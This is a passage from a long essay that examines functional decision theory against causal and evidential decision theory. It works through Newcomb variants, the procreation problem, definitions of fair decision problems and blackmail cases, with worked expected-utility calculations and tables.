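MacAskill also objects that a predictor need not model the agent's reasoning at all, so even a perfect test for whether two agents share an algorithm would not satisfy him. The predictor might know only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. She might instead rely on the agent's past behaviour, or paint box A the agent's favourite colour to encourage the agent to take it. She need not be very reliable either. With the usual sums and an opaque box B, EDT recommends taking one box if, given either choice, the prediction is more than 50.05 per cent likely to be right. Yet FDT seems to treat these methods as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks the intuition in favour of taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked, so a theory that follows it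 only when the predictor does something like simulate the agent loses much of its motivation.

Several commenters were happy to take both boxes. If the predictor fills box B for every Scot and never for the English, an Englishwoman who leaves the $1,000 gets nothing. One commenter pointed out that EDT might agree, because once the agent knows her own nationality and knows that the predictor considered nothing else, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. The figure of 50.05 per cent applies only to an agent who does not already know what the predictor knew. This weakens the example considerably, since an agent with this knowledge has no reason under any of the three theories to leave the $1,000. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* points out that Scots who understand the set-up do best of all, because they can take both boxes and get the million as well as the $1,000.

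Demski was more sympathetic to the objection. He thought FDT, as people usually understand it, recommends taking both boxes more often than he would like, although he saw no need for it to always agree with EDT. He also suggested that the pattern among Scots might partly depend on the agent's reasoning after all. Suppose a tenth of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and it helps explain why they and the agent take both boxes. When the agent imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine those other Scots choosing differently too. The predictor's opinion of Scots would then change a little, though probably not enough to affect what the predictor puts in the box.

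If a shared fairy tale can create this kind of dependence, a shared upbringing surely can, and a father might count even if he had never followed FDT. But it is hard to count upbringing without also counting genes and lesions. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT's defenders have no good measure of how much one algorithm would change if another did. They could use the probability of the second output given the first, but an agent who reasoned this way would be following a form of EDT and would refuse to smoke because of the lesion. They could apply the measure only to other algorithms, but Bentham's Bulldog replies with a case in which an algorithm checks people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it, and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent would again refuse to smoke, for a reason that FDT's defenders reject.

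### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp boundary between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose that some physical process makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in it. The process is like the lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone inspects the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend taking one box in this case because a person is making a prediction, and he finds that distinction arbitrary. The inspector's understanding of what she is doing could range from none to complete, and FDT's recommendation would have to switch somewhere in that range.

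A commenter who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, rejected the example. The commenter argued that the process exists before the agent decides and does not depend on her decision, so someone who reads it learns nothing that depends on her decision either. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes whether or not there is an inspector. The commenter added that decisions often switch abruptly. If the price of one of two hotels rises a penny at a time, one more penny will eventually make a traveller book the other. Demski made a similar point about expected utility in general, and noted that small changes can flip CDT's recommendations as well.

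The hotel comparison works if the values change smoothly. When the traveller switches, the two hotels are about equally good, so her choice hardly matters. The same is true for an agent who is unsure whether a predictor's forecast depends on her decision function. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and let the predictor be right 99 per cent of the time in that case. Taking one box gains her 980,000*q* dollars in expectation and costs her $1,000, so she switches to one box when *q* reaches just over one in a thousand, where the two choices are worth almost the same.

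But if dependence is either present or absent, and the agent knows exactly where the boundary lies, a tiny change in the predictor's brain could turn taking one box from a loss of $1,000 into an expected gain of $979,000. The hotel comparison does not make that more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares apparently want to avoid such a jump, because they write that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, but they do not explain how to measure the weakening.

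*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the recommendation can switch more than once. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor bases the prediction on her nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd person who is a good but limited judge of character. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes both boxes again in real life.

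### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Even when it is clear who runs the function, the agent has to suppose that the function gives an output it does not give. Schwarz compares this with proof by contradiction, in which a mathematician supposes, say, that there is a largest prime and derives an absurdity. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent who reasons this way can conclude that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The man in the procreation problem could equally conclude that if FDT recommended declining, he would both exist and not exist. MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and finds that its laws of nature would be so different that it would contain no atoms and nothing of value.

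Supposing that FDT has a different output also seems to make the agent's probabilities break the ordinary rules. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that her supposition is false, so she is certain both of some premises and of something they rule out. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preference and belief. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities still obey the rules after she has supposed something.

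Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the mathematicians do not know which of the two it is. An agent who has worked out what FDT recommends must suppose that FDT recommends something else, knowing that this is false.

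One possible way around the problem is for the agent to ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. But the predictor modelled the function she actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she would have to imagine the predictor making its forecast as if that function behaved differently, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid. The simpler question would have worked well for the man in the procreation problem. If he alone used a different function, his father would still have had him, and he could decline to have children.

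Demski thinks that logical induction largely answers the worry about probability. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It keeps many of the useful features of ordinary probabilities without requiring an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. So far, though, it only lets researchers ask how likely one mathematical claim is given another. An agent who relied on these conditional probabilities would behave more like a follower of EDT, and would match FDT in some problems but not in general.

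He also points to toy models. In one, modal UDT, an agent works out its options from what it can and cannot prove about itself, so even a fully determined agent has well-defined alternatives to compare. Another treats a decision problem as a single-player game, drawn as a branching tree, and requires no impossible suppositions. These models show that reasoning like FDT's can be consistent in a simplified setting. They help less with a father and son, because whoever draws the tree has to decide beforehand which choices must match.

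Demski concedes that the difficulty is so serious that it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it. He first argued that CDT could not avoid it either, because facts about physics are ultimately mathematical facts. He withdrew this argument after another commenter replied that one can define what would happen if a physical system were in a different state.

### What stays the same

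Schwarz also asks whether an agent who imagines FDT giving a different answer to one problem than it actually does must hold its answers to other problems fixed. This question bears directly on the father's case. If those answers can change too, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different kind of problem.

A commenter on Schwarz's post illustrated the danger with an aeroplane that has three identical autopilots. They send commands to a circuit that follows the majority, so a fault in one does no harm. An autopilot that followed CDT would calculate that its command made no difference, because the other two could outvote it. It does better to suppose that all three give the same command. But if it must also suppose that they gave this command at every similar moment earlier in the flight, the plane's supposed position will not match its instruments.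 The commenter thought that FDT would crash the plane. Schwarz agreed that an agent that supposes a different past is likely to choose badly when a situation calls for fine adjustments, but he wanted a simpler example to confirm it.

The FDT formula suggests an answer, because the agent intervenes on the output for one particular input, which includes what she has observed. The instruments show different readings at each moment, so the autopilots can evaluate a different command for the present readings without changing any earlier command. This works only if the outputs for other inputs stay the same.

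### How alike a father and child must be

If father and son run the same algorithm, the father's choice is relevant to the son's decision only if both had the same input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, that input includes all the agent's probabilities and observations, and no human father has ever shared all of these with his son. Read strictly, the formula gives the son no reason to think that choosing differently would have changed his father's choice, so he should decline to procreate. The lineage model avoids this result only by giving everyone the same evidence.

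Requiring an exact match between algorithms avoids the counterexample, but it leaves FDT with hardly any distinctive implications for human beings. Bentham's Bulldog notes in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that a realistic predictor does not run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, and asks how FDT applies to brothers or near-copies. Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to cover predictors who work from notes, so they need to allow some differences between the algorithms.

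*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* allows two people's algorithms to match over only a narrow range of choices. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer and have nothing else in common. The post also cites research on games between computer programs that can read each other's code. In early work, programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, but researchers later built programs that could cooperate with programs whose code was different. So a partial match can be enough for cooperation, at least when each side can inspect the other, but a son cannot inspect the reasoning his father went through before the son existed.

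By this looser standard, a father and son could match on whether to accept a miserable life for the sake of having existed. If they do, it is because both followed the same theory correctly, just as calculators of different makes agree because both add correctly. Family resemblance is irrelevant, since a father might share his son's temperament, voice and opinions but have had a child on impulse, in which case his choice did not depend on what FDT recommends. The son therefore needs to know how his father decided, and few people decide whether to have children by calculating expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares published their theory in 2017, too recently for many generations to have followed it deliberately, though people may have reasoned in a similar way before it had a name.

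The two men's circumstances also have to be similar enough. FDT can recommend that one man have a child and another decline if a miserable life is worth 60 to the first and 20 to the second. Supposing a different recommendation for the first man need not change the recommendation for the second.

Suppose the son thinks there is a 0.9 probability that his father faced a choice of this general kind, a 0.8 probability that he followed FDT if so, and a 0.5 probability that their circumstances were then similar enough for one output of the algorithm to determine both choices. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 0.36. If *g* is 100 and the father would have had a child whenever their choices were not linked in this way, FDT requires the son to accept a loss of up to 36. A son following FDT would therefore decline to have a child if he would lose 40, but would have one if he would lose 30, based on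 a guess about how his father reasoned.

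## Which decision problems are fair tests

Heighn argues that even if the son has good evidence that his father followed FDT in the same choice, the problem is unfair and so doesn't count against FDT. Anyone can make a theory look bad by inventing a problem that penalises its followers, so FDT's defenders need to explain which problems are fair tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT, and often better, whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They call such problems fair. Her behaviour includes what she would do as well as what she does, so a predictor may reward a choice before the agent makes it. But the outcome of a fair problem must not depend on which theory she follows, or on what she would do in some other problem.

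### Alphabetical decision theory

Defenders of CDT were the first to complain about fairness. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later David Lewis, argued that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish people for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with alphabetical decision theory, which tells an agent to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The rule usually gives bad advice, but a predictor could make it look excellent by paying everyone who follows it and punishing everyone else. This wouldn't show that people should choose alphabetically. A defender of CDT can likewise say that Newcomb's predictor just happens to pay irrational people.

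Yudkowsky and Soares answer that how an agent reaches her decision makes no difference to Newcomb's predictor. Someone who chose alphabetically between "one box" and "two boxes" would take one box and get the million, just as a follower of FDT does. A follower of CDT could get it too, if she predictably took one box.

They add that a critic can explain away a theory's success by saying "this problem rewards irrationality" only if there is separate evidence that the theory is bad. Alphabetical decision theory gives absurd advice in other problems, and they think EDT does so in the smoking lesion problem. Dismissing FDT because of Newcomb's problem alone would assume what the critics need to prove. This demand is reasonable, but the critics can try to meet it with the procreation problem, which is meant to provide such evidence.

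### A game against one's own copy

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory does best in every possible problem. They imagine one mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to agents who follow EDT, and another who gives it only to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Agents who follow FDT get nothing from either. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is no evidence about which theory is better for making decisions.

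They also say only that FDT "does appear" to be superior in fair problems. They have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses, but they acknowledge that the claim depends on finding a satisfactory definition of fairness. In a footnote they describe a problem that their definition does not handle well. Someone has a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win it.

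The game's rule mentions only acts and is the same for everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares still find the game unfair to Fiona. They think her result should be compared with Carl's result in a different game, where the copy is of Carl. They do not know how to convert problems this way in general, or whether a suitable counterpart always exists.

### Procreation with a matching father

A commenter under Schwarz's post made the fairness objection to the procreation problem in January 2022. A son who follows CDT chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while a son who follows FDT chooses between a miserable life and no life. The commenter argued that if the son who follows FDT ends up worse off, it is because he had worse options, so nobody should say that CDT does better in this problem.

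Heighn proposes a replacement called Procreation*, in which the child knows that the father followed the same theory as the child, whichever theory that is, and still has reason to believe that the father faced the same choice. Heighn says followers of FDT then have children and exist, while followers of CDT decline and do not exist, so FDT wins. This is the kind of conversion that the footnote about Fiona calls for.

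Heighn's result holds exactly only if the father is certain to have faced the same choice. Suppose instead that he faced it with probability *p* and would otherwise have had a child. As before, a good life is worth 100, a miserable one 60, and never existing 0.

| *p* | FDT: chance of existing | FDT: expected utility | CDT: chance of existing | CDT: expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
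| 0.9 | 1 | 60 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 70 | 0.7 | 70 |

In the last row FDT also recommends declining, so the two theories tie. FDT never does worse than CDT, but this result was almost guaranteed, because Procreation* scores the theories by the quantity that FDT maximises. The expected utilities for CDT are the same numbers that an FDT agent calculates for declining, and FDT recommends having a child only when 60 is more than the expected utility of declining. As in the earlier comparison of FDT and CDT family lines, CDT comes out ahead at *p* = 0.9 or 0.5 if one counts only the children who exist.

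Procreation* changes the father's decision theory as well as the child's. If the father followed FDT when he faced the same choice, his son exists and can have a life worth 100 by declining to procreate. If the father followed CDT, he has no son, whatever theory the son would have followed. The FDT family does better because of what the father did, which is also what made the son's sacrifice look pointless in the original case.

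Heighn debated the original case with omnizoid, an online critic of FDT, and *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* records the exchange. Heighn said that followers of FDT could not do better than to have the child. Omnizoid replied that they could follow CDT and stay childless. Heighn answered that following CDT was not one of the options, since the only choice was whether to have a child.

But an FDT son could decline to have a child, and if he did, he would have a good life. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same answer to followers of CDT who complain about Newcomb's predictor, saying that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Heighn could respond that if FDT recommended declining, the son would not exist to enjoy that life. But that response uses FDT's own method of working out what would happen. By CDT's method, both sons have the same two options.

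The requirement that beliefs be accurate, which Schwarz quoted with two question marks after it, does not remove the problem either. It would exclude a son whose evidence about his father was misleading, but the three people in the line described earlier have accurate probabilities about their fathers.

Schwarz gave a more general answer to the charge of unfairness on LessWrong, where Heighn asked what would follow if someone decided to punish agents for using CDT. Schwarz replied that this could certainly happen, and does in Newcomb's problem. Heighn disagreed, because Newcomb's predictor punishes people for taking both boxes, which is what CDT recommends. Schwarz also said he would bet that most people share his intuition about the procreation problem, and that a counterintuitive claim needs better arguments than an intuitive one. He thought FDT's advice to have a child was plainly wrong,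 so he did not need to show that CDT wins some fair contest.

### Payments that depend on what FDT recommends

In May 2020 a commenter under Schwarz's post devised a more everyday case, which Schwarz restated more clearly. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, although she can't make him return it. She convinces him that before Monday she read Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and worked out what FDT would recommend to him on Friday. It recommends returning the $9, and this amused her so much that she paid him $20. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have paid him only $10.

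If Fred follows FDT, he compares two possible outputs of the theory. If the output is to return the money, he gets $20, gives back $9 and has $11. If the output is to keep the money, he has $10. So he hands over $9 of his wages, even though all $20 is in his wallet. If he follows CDT, he keeps the $20.

Alice does not need to know which theory Fred follows. Anyone who returns the $9 ends up with $11, and anyone who refuses ends up with $20. The commenter concluded that her behaviour is fair by any normal definition. The commenter also suspected that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is attractive because the million is presented as a gift and the extra $1,000 as a temptation to greed. To remove this effect, the commenter made the $20 Fred's own earnings. Schwarz later added a link to the case in his post as another example in which followers of CDT do better.

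A defender of FDT can treat Alice like the person who owns a copy of Fiona. Her payment depends on what FDT recommends, which determines Fred's own behaviour only if he follows FDT. If he follows CDT, she is in effect rewarding him for what somebody else would do. In the corresponding problem for CDT, Alice would work out what CDT recommends. She would find that it recommends keeping the money, and she would pay Fred $10. Fred would then get $10 by following CDT in CDT's version of the problem and $11 by following FDT in FDT's version.

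The same kind of problem had appeared on LessWrong years earlier, in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier theory by Yudkowsky that also recommends taking one box. A truthful predictor offers the usual two boxes and says she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. If the simulated agent took only box B, she put $1,000,000 in it, and otherwise she left it empty. A TDT agent reasons that it will do whatever the simulated agent did, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor put almost $1,000,000 in box A, the CDT agent would get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

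A second problem in the post has ten boxes, of which the agent may take one. The predictor runs many simulations of an agent who follows TDT and puts $1,000,000 in the box that this agent is least likely to choose, or the lowest-numbered of these if several tie. The best a follower of TDT can do is choose at random, for a 10 per cent chance of winning. Everyone else can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT follower's chance would fall to one in a thousand, while everyone else would still be certain to win. Both problems also work against FDT if the predictor simulates a follower of FDT instead.

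The post contrasts these problems with one called Discrimination, which is plainly unfair because the predictor leaves box B empty if she detects that the agent follows TDT. In the other two problems, she never examines the real agent.

Some commenters replied that followers of the two theories were not really facing the same problem, because a follower of CDT knows that she is not the simulated agent, while a follower of TDT cannot be sure. One of these commenters agreed that this was a kind of unfairness, but said Yudkowsky's definition did not cover it. Another commenter imagined an agent whose program differs from TDT in some trivial way, such as an extra comment in the code. This agent would know that she was not the simulated one, so she could take both boxes.

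If an agent uses this trick and treats every trivial difference as a reason to think that her choice is independent of another agent's, she may also stop cooperating with near-copies of herself in a prisoner's dilemma. The predictor could also always simulate the altered program. One commenter thought an agent might ignore the difference in the prisoner's dilemma but use it in the problem with the predictor, because the two prisoners are in matching positions while the real agent and the simulated one are not. That may work for some versions, but it requires a theory of when differences matter, which FDT lacks.

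In another variant, followers of both theories face the same setup. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT or of TDT, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes one box. A real TDT follower takes one box and finds the million half the time, for an average of $500,000. A real CDT follower takes both boxes and is equally likely to get $1,000 or $1,001,000, for an average of $501,000. The TDT follower could not do better by taking both boxes, because the simulated agent would then also take both, whichever theory it followed, and she would get only $1,000.

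A commenter objected that CDT still gives worse advice here. If both theories recommended one box, every agent would get $1,000,000. By recommending both boxes, CDT costs its own followers $499,000 each and TDT's followers $500,000 each. That is a real criticism of CDT, but it doesn't show that FDT's followers always do at least as well. They end up $1,000 behind CDT's followers in this problem, even though it doesn't single out their theory.

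### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz approaches fairness by asking when an agent should commit to taking one box. Many of his students favoured taking one box because a commitment to do so would make the predictor likely to supply the million. Schwarz agrees that an agent who knows about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should make that commitment if she can. But he argues that whether people should commit now, in case they ever face the problem, depends on what else they might face.

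In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, an agent again has a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque one or both. A demon has tried to detect what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It leaves the opaque box empty if she would take one box there, and puts in $1,000,000 if she would take both. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, as Schwarz confirmed to a commenter. An agent who does so gets $1,000 if she would take one box in the original problem and $1,001,000 if she would take both.

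Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this with their mind reader case, which their definition excludes because the payoff depends on a choice in a different problem. Schwarz thinks the two cases are completely analogous. In each, someone gives a million dollars to people with a certain disposition, who can do nothing about it by the time they choose.

The one difference is that the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecast the agent's present choice, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge no choice between the boxes in front of her would have satisfied the demon. This matters under FDT but not under CDT, since her choice has no causal effect on the money in either problem.

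How an agent should prepare depends on which problem she is more likely to meet. Let *f* be the probability that she meets Newcomb's problem, and 1 − *f* the probability that she meets the Revenge. Suppose the predictor and the demon are each right 99 per cent of the time. If she is disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem, she can expect $990,000 there and $11,000 in the Revenge. If she is disposed to take both, she can expect $11,000 in Newcomb's problem and $991,000 in the Revenge. The first disposition is better only if *f* is greater than about 0.5003.

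An FDT agent who knew these odds would take them into account. She does not condition on which problem she has met, so her output for Newcomb's problem affects her expected winnings in both. If the two problems were equally likely, she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that policy is worth $501,000 and taking one box is worth $500,500. Together, the two form one larger problem in which everything depends on her behaviour, so it is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, and FDT does as well as CDT. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair only if it is treated as a separate problem, and the definition does not specify what counts as a single problem.

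### Punishing people for following a theory

The crudest counterexamples harm people for following FDT. Schwarz imagines someone who offers followers of FDT only bad and worse options, but offers followers of CDT great ones. An engineer building an agent for that environment should not choose FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the actual world is a little like this, because academic philosophers will think a follower of FDT is silly, which will make her sad.

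One reply to that essay points out that for any theory, one can describe a world that rewards everyone except that theory's followers. Such worlds therefore cannot show that one theory is better than another. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, and so should the critics. Omnizoid writes in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that if someone rigs the world against rational people, being rational will sometimes not benefit them. Defenders of CDT have long said the same about Newcomb's problem.

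In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses a world of this kind more narrowly, to answer one argument for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. If long-dead predictors had filled some opaque boxes, and he knew what was in them but she did not, he would want her to follow CDT. These examples weaken the argument about the daughter, which needs a claim about which problems she will actually face, but they do not refute FDT.

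### Whether the definition favours FDT

*Problematic Problems for TDT* gives a test of fairness that doesn't rely on any ideas specific to FDT. The reward must depend only on what the agent chooses in the problem, not on how she chooses or what she would choose elsewhere. So any two agents who make the same choice can expect the same payoff. The table applies this test to each case and gives the reason a defender of FDT could offer for excluding that case. The figures for Newcomb's Revenge assume that the demon makes no mistake, and the figures for Procreation* assume it is certain that the father faced the same choice.

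| Case | FDT agent | CDT agent | Same choice, same payoff? | Defender's reason for excluding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | $990,000 | $11,000 | Yes | None |
| Procreation*  | 60 | Never exists | Yes | None |
| Procreation, father follows FDT | 60 | 100 | Yes | The father's theory is FDT whatever the son's is |
| Alice and Fred | $11 | $20 | Yes | Alice responds to FDT's advice, whatever Fred does |
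| Two boxes, simulated FDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Yes | The simulated agent matches only followers of FDT |
| Ten boxes, simulated FDT agent | $100,000 on average | $1,000,000 | Yes | The same |
| Coin decides whom to simulate | $500,000 on average | $501,000 on average | Yes | Half the time the payoff depends on another theory's advice |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | No | The payoff depends on a choice in another problem |
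| Punishment for following FDT | Bad options | Good options | No | The payoff depends on the agent's theory |

The neutral test excludes only the last two cases. If this test defines fairness, FDT loses several fair problems and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is false. To save the claim, a defender must also exclude the five cases in the middle of the table, by arguing that in each one the same act would have had a different result for a follower of FDT. For example, if an FDT Fred had kept the money, Alice would have paid him $10, whereas a CDT Fred who keeps it has $20.

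But no FDT Fred who actually kept the money would have found only $10 in his wallet. The $10 comes from supposing that FDT itself recommends something else, so this stronger notion of fairness relies on subjunctive dependence. It requires that the same output lead to the same outcome for every theory's followers, where FDT's method is used to work out which outcome follows from each output. If all of them face the same list of outputs and outcomes, FDT picks the best item on the list, so the claim that no theory can beat it is true by definition.

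Schwarz reached a similar conclusion in his referee's report by asking what "depends" means in Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. If the word covers any dependence that the agent's evidence supports, EDT will often do better than FDT, and EDT's defenders will call this the right standard. Defenders of CDT will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better over the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thought it was "tailored to FDT".

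MacAskill calls it a weak argument to claim success in a class of problems that nobody has defined or shown to be of interest. He also thinks the claim begs the question even in the standard cases, since a defender of CDT believes that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the higher expected utility. The dispute is about how to calculate expected utility. Demski replied that UDT has a clear standard of success, which is expected utility according to the prior. That standard is more precise than fairness, but critics who think an agent should use what she has learned will not accept it as neutral.

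This objection succeeds against using fair problems as evidence for FDT, but it does not show that FDT is wrong. Critics cannot use the final payoffs as evidence against FDT either, because its defenders reject any comparison of sons that holds their fathers fixed. The two sides would first have to agree on which agents to compare.

Defenders can also argue for their preferred problems without defining fairness, by saying that people often respond to predictions of one another's choices but hardly ever punish anyone for following a decision theory. A commenter on Schwarz's discussion of Newcomb's Revenge made this argument in April 2023, citing an essay by Soares. The commenter said that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people constantly decide whether to trust someone with money or power by judging her character. A trustworthy person gets the money or power and gives up what she could have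 gained by abusing it, much like an agent who takes one box.

Schwarz answered that such cases look common only on a crude view of what people want. An agent who cares only about money or time in prison may often face something like Newcomb's problem. But real people also care about each other, their reputations and doing the right thing. Someone who would hate to betray a friend has a reason to keep her word even under CDT, so CDT and FDT agree about what she should do.

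The comparison with everyday trust has a further weakness. An employer may hire a woman because he saw her return a lost wallet and expects her to be honest at work too. His decision depends on what she did in a different situation, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition the case is no fairer than Newcomb's Revenge. If he goes only by her reputation or upbringing, he resembles the predictor who knows only an agent's nationality. A lender who works out whether a borrower would repay this particular loan is much closer to Newcomb's predictor. The argument from frequency therefore needs an estimate of how often people predict each other as the lender does, and neither the commenter nor Schwarz gives one.

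## Refusing blackmail after the threat has been made

Blackmail is a fair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition when the blackmailer picks his victims by working out who would pay, because he is responding to what each of them would do in that situation. FDT's defenders therefore can't dismiss this case as unfair. It is also more realistic than a case involving a vengeful demon.

Schwarz uses the case to illustrate a view decision theorists have traditionally accepted, that people are sometimes better off being irrational. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he responds by exposing her, everyone learns about both the blackmail and the indiscretion, so both suffer. Donald would rather pay. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If he were irrational enough to expose her even though this would hurt him more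 than paying, and she knew it, she would leave him alone. Yudkowsky and Soares think that refusing is the rational choice, and that the traditional view is wrong to call it irrational.

A reader called Vic suggested in March 2020 that Donald needs only to seem irrational. Schwarz agreed, but thought there was also a sense in which people in such cases would do better if they really were irrational and always had been. Blackmailers avoid a man who only seems stubborn, and he can still pay if one threatens him anyway. But the better Stormy is at reading people, the less this bluff helps Donald. If she is a very good forecaster, he can't convince her that he would refuse unless he really would.

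Schwarz then makes the stakes more lopsided, so that the victim's secret would ruin her and the blackmailer wants a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks she should clearly pay. As he reads FDT, she should refuse, because someone who refuses would probably not have been threatened. He asks how that could be relevant, since she has been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Her options are losing $1 and losing everything. Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay.

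He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react, but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might receive a threat. He also specifies that the victim is certain, with good reason, that she will never be in a similar situation again. She therefore lacks the usual reason for refusing, which is to build a reputation that deters later blackmailers.

The clarification about reliability answers an argument by artifax, the commenter who traced the procreation problem back to the first ancestor. Artifax argued that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, a victim who has received a threat can be certain that she won't follow FDT, so nobody ever suffers for following FDT. If he does make mistakes, artifax continued, FDT agents still do better more often than they do worse, so FDT is still better overall. That doesn't follow, because ruin is far worse than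 paying $1. Whether FDT is better overall also depends on how rare the mistakes are.

### When an FDT agent refuses

Let *H* be the victim's loss from exposure, *d* the blackmailer's demand, and *e* the probability that he mispredicts whether she would pay. He threatens her only if he predicts that she would. If her decision function outputs "refuse", he threatens her with probability *e*, and her expected loss is *eH*. If it outputs "pay", he threatens her with probability 1 − *e*, and her expected loss is (1 − *e*)*d*. An FDT agent therefore refuses when *eH* is less than (1 − *e*)*d*, which means when *e* is below *d*/(*H* + *d*).

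With *H* at $1,000,000 and *d* at $1, she refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. If he errs 1 per cent of the time, refusing costs her $10,000 on average and paying costs 99 cents, so she pays. She would also pay a blackmailer who was right 99.99 per cent of the time. Larger demands make her much less willing:

| Cost of exposure | Demand | FDT recommends refusing if the error rate is below |
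|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | about 9 per cent |
| $100,000 | $99,000 | about 50 per cent |

A CDT agent who has received the threat pays in every row, however reliable the blackmailer is, because the demand is always smaller than the loss from exposure. The rarity of blackmailers doesn't change the FDT agent's choice, because if only one person in a thousand ever attracts a blackmailer, both expected losses shrink by the same factor.

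Some blackmailers threaten everyone without trying to forecast anything. Suppose that a fraction *u* of them do this and the rest always forecast correctly. A refuser then receives a threat with probability *u* and loses *uH* on average, while a payer always receives one and loses *d*. So an FDT agent refuses only if *u* is below *d*/*H*, which is again one in a million for the $1 demand. If one blackmailer in a thousand threatens everyone, refusing costs her $1,000 on average, and she pays any demand smaller than that. If all of them do, she pays any demand smaller than *H*, as a follower of CDT would.

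Both calculations depend on the ratio *r*, which is the probability that the blackmailer threatens a refuser divided by the probability that he threatens a payer. An FDT agent refuses when *r* is below *d*/*H*. When the demand is trivial, *d*/*H* is very small, and *r* would be far above it for a human blackmailer who was merely an excellent judge of character.

### What James and Schwarz disagreed about

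In October 2022 James, who had also called the procreation problem impossible, told Schwarz that Schwarz had made a major mistake about blackmail. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people whatever they are like, James wrote, FDT recommends paying a small enough demand, and it even specifies how small if the blackmailer's failings are described precisely. James also thought the example relied on an intuition about the ratio between the demand and the cost of exposure. If exposure would cost $100,000, one probably shouldn't pay $99,000 to prevent it but probably should pay $1. An FDT agent agrees with him over a wide range of error rates. She refuses the $99,000 demand unless the blackmailer is hardly more accurate than a coin toss, and pays the $1 unless he errs less than once in 100,000 cases.

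Schwarz accepted that FDT might recommend paying $1, depending on how fallible the blackmailer was. But he said that in some possible scenario the blackmailer was highly reliable, though not perfect, and FDT recommended refusing. He asked whether James denied this, and if not, where the major mistake was.

Given the threshold, both were right about what FDT recommends. It recommends paying if the blackmailer errs once in a hundred cases, which is consistent with being "not infallible", but refusing if the blackmailer errs once in ten million, which is consistent with being "extremely reliable". The post now contains both phrases, but James quoted the clarification without the words "extremely reliable", which may be why he thought the mistake was so obvious.

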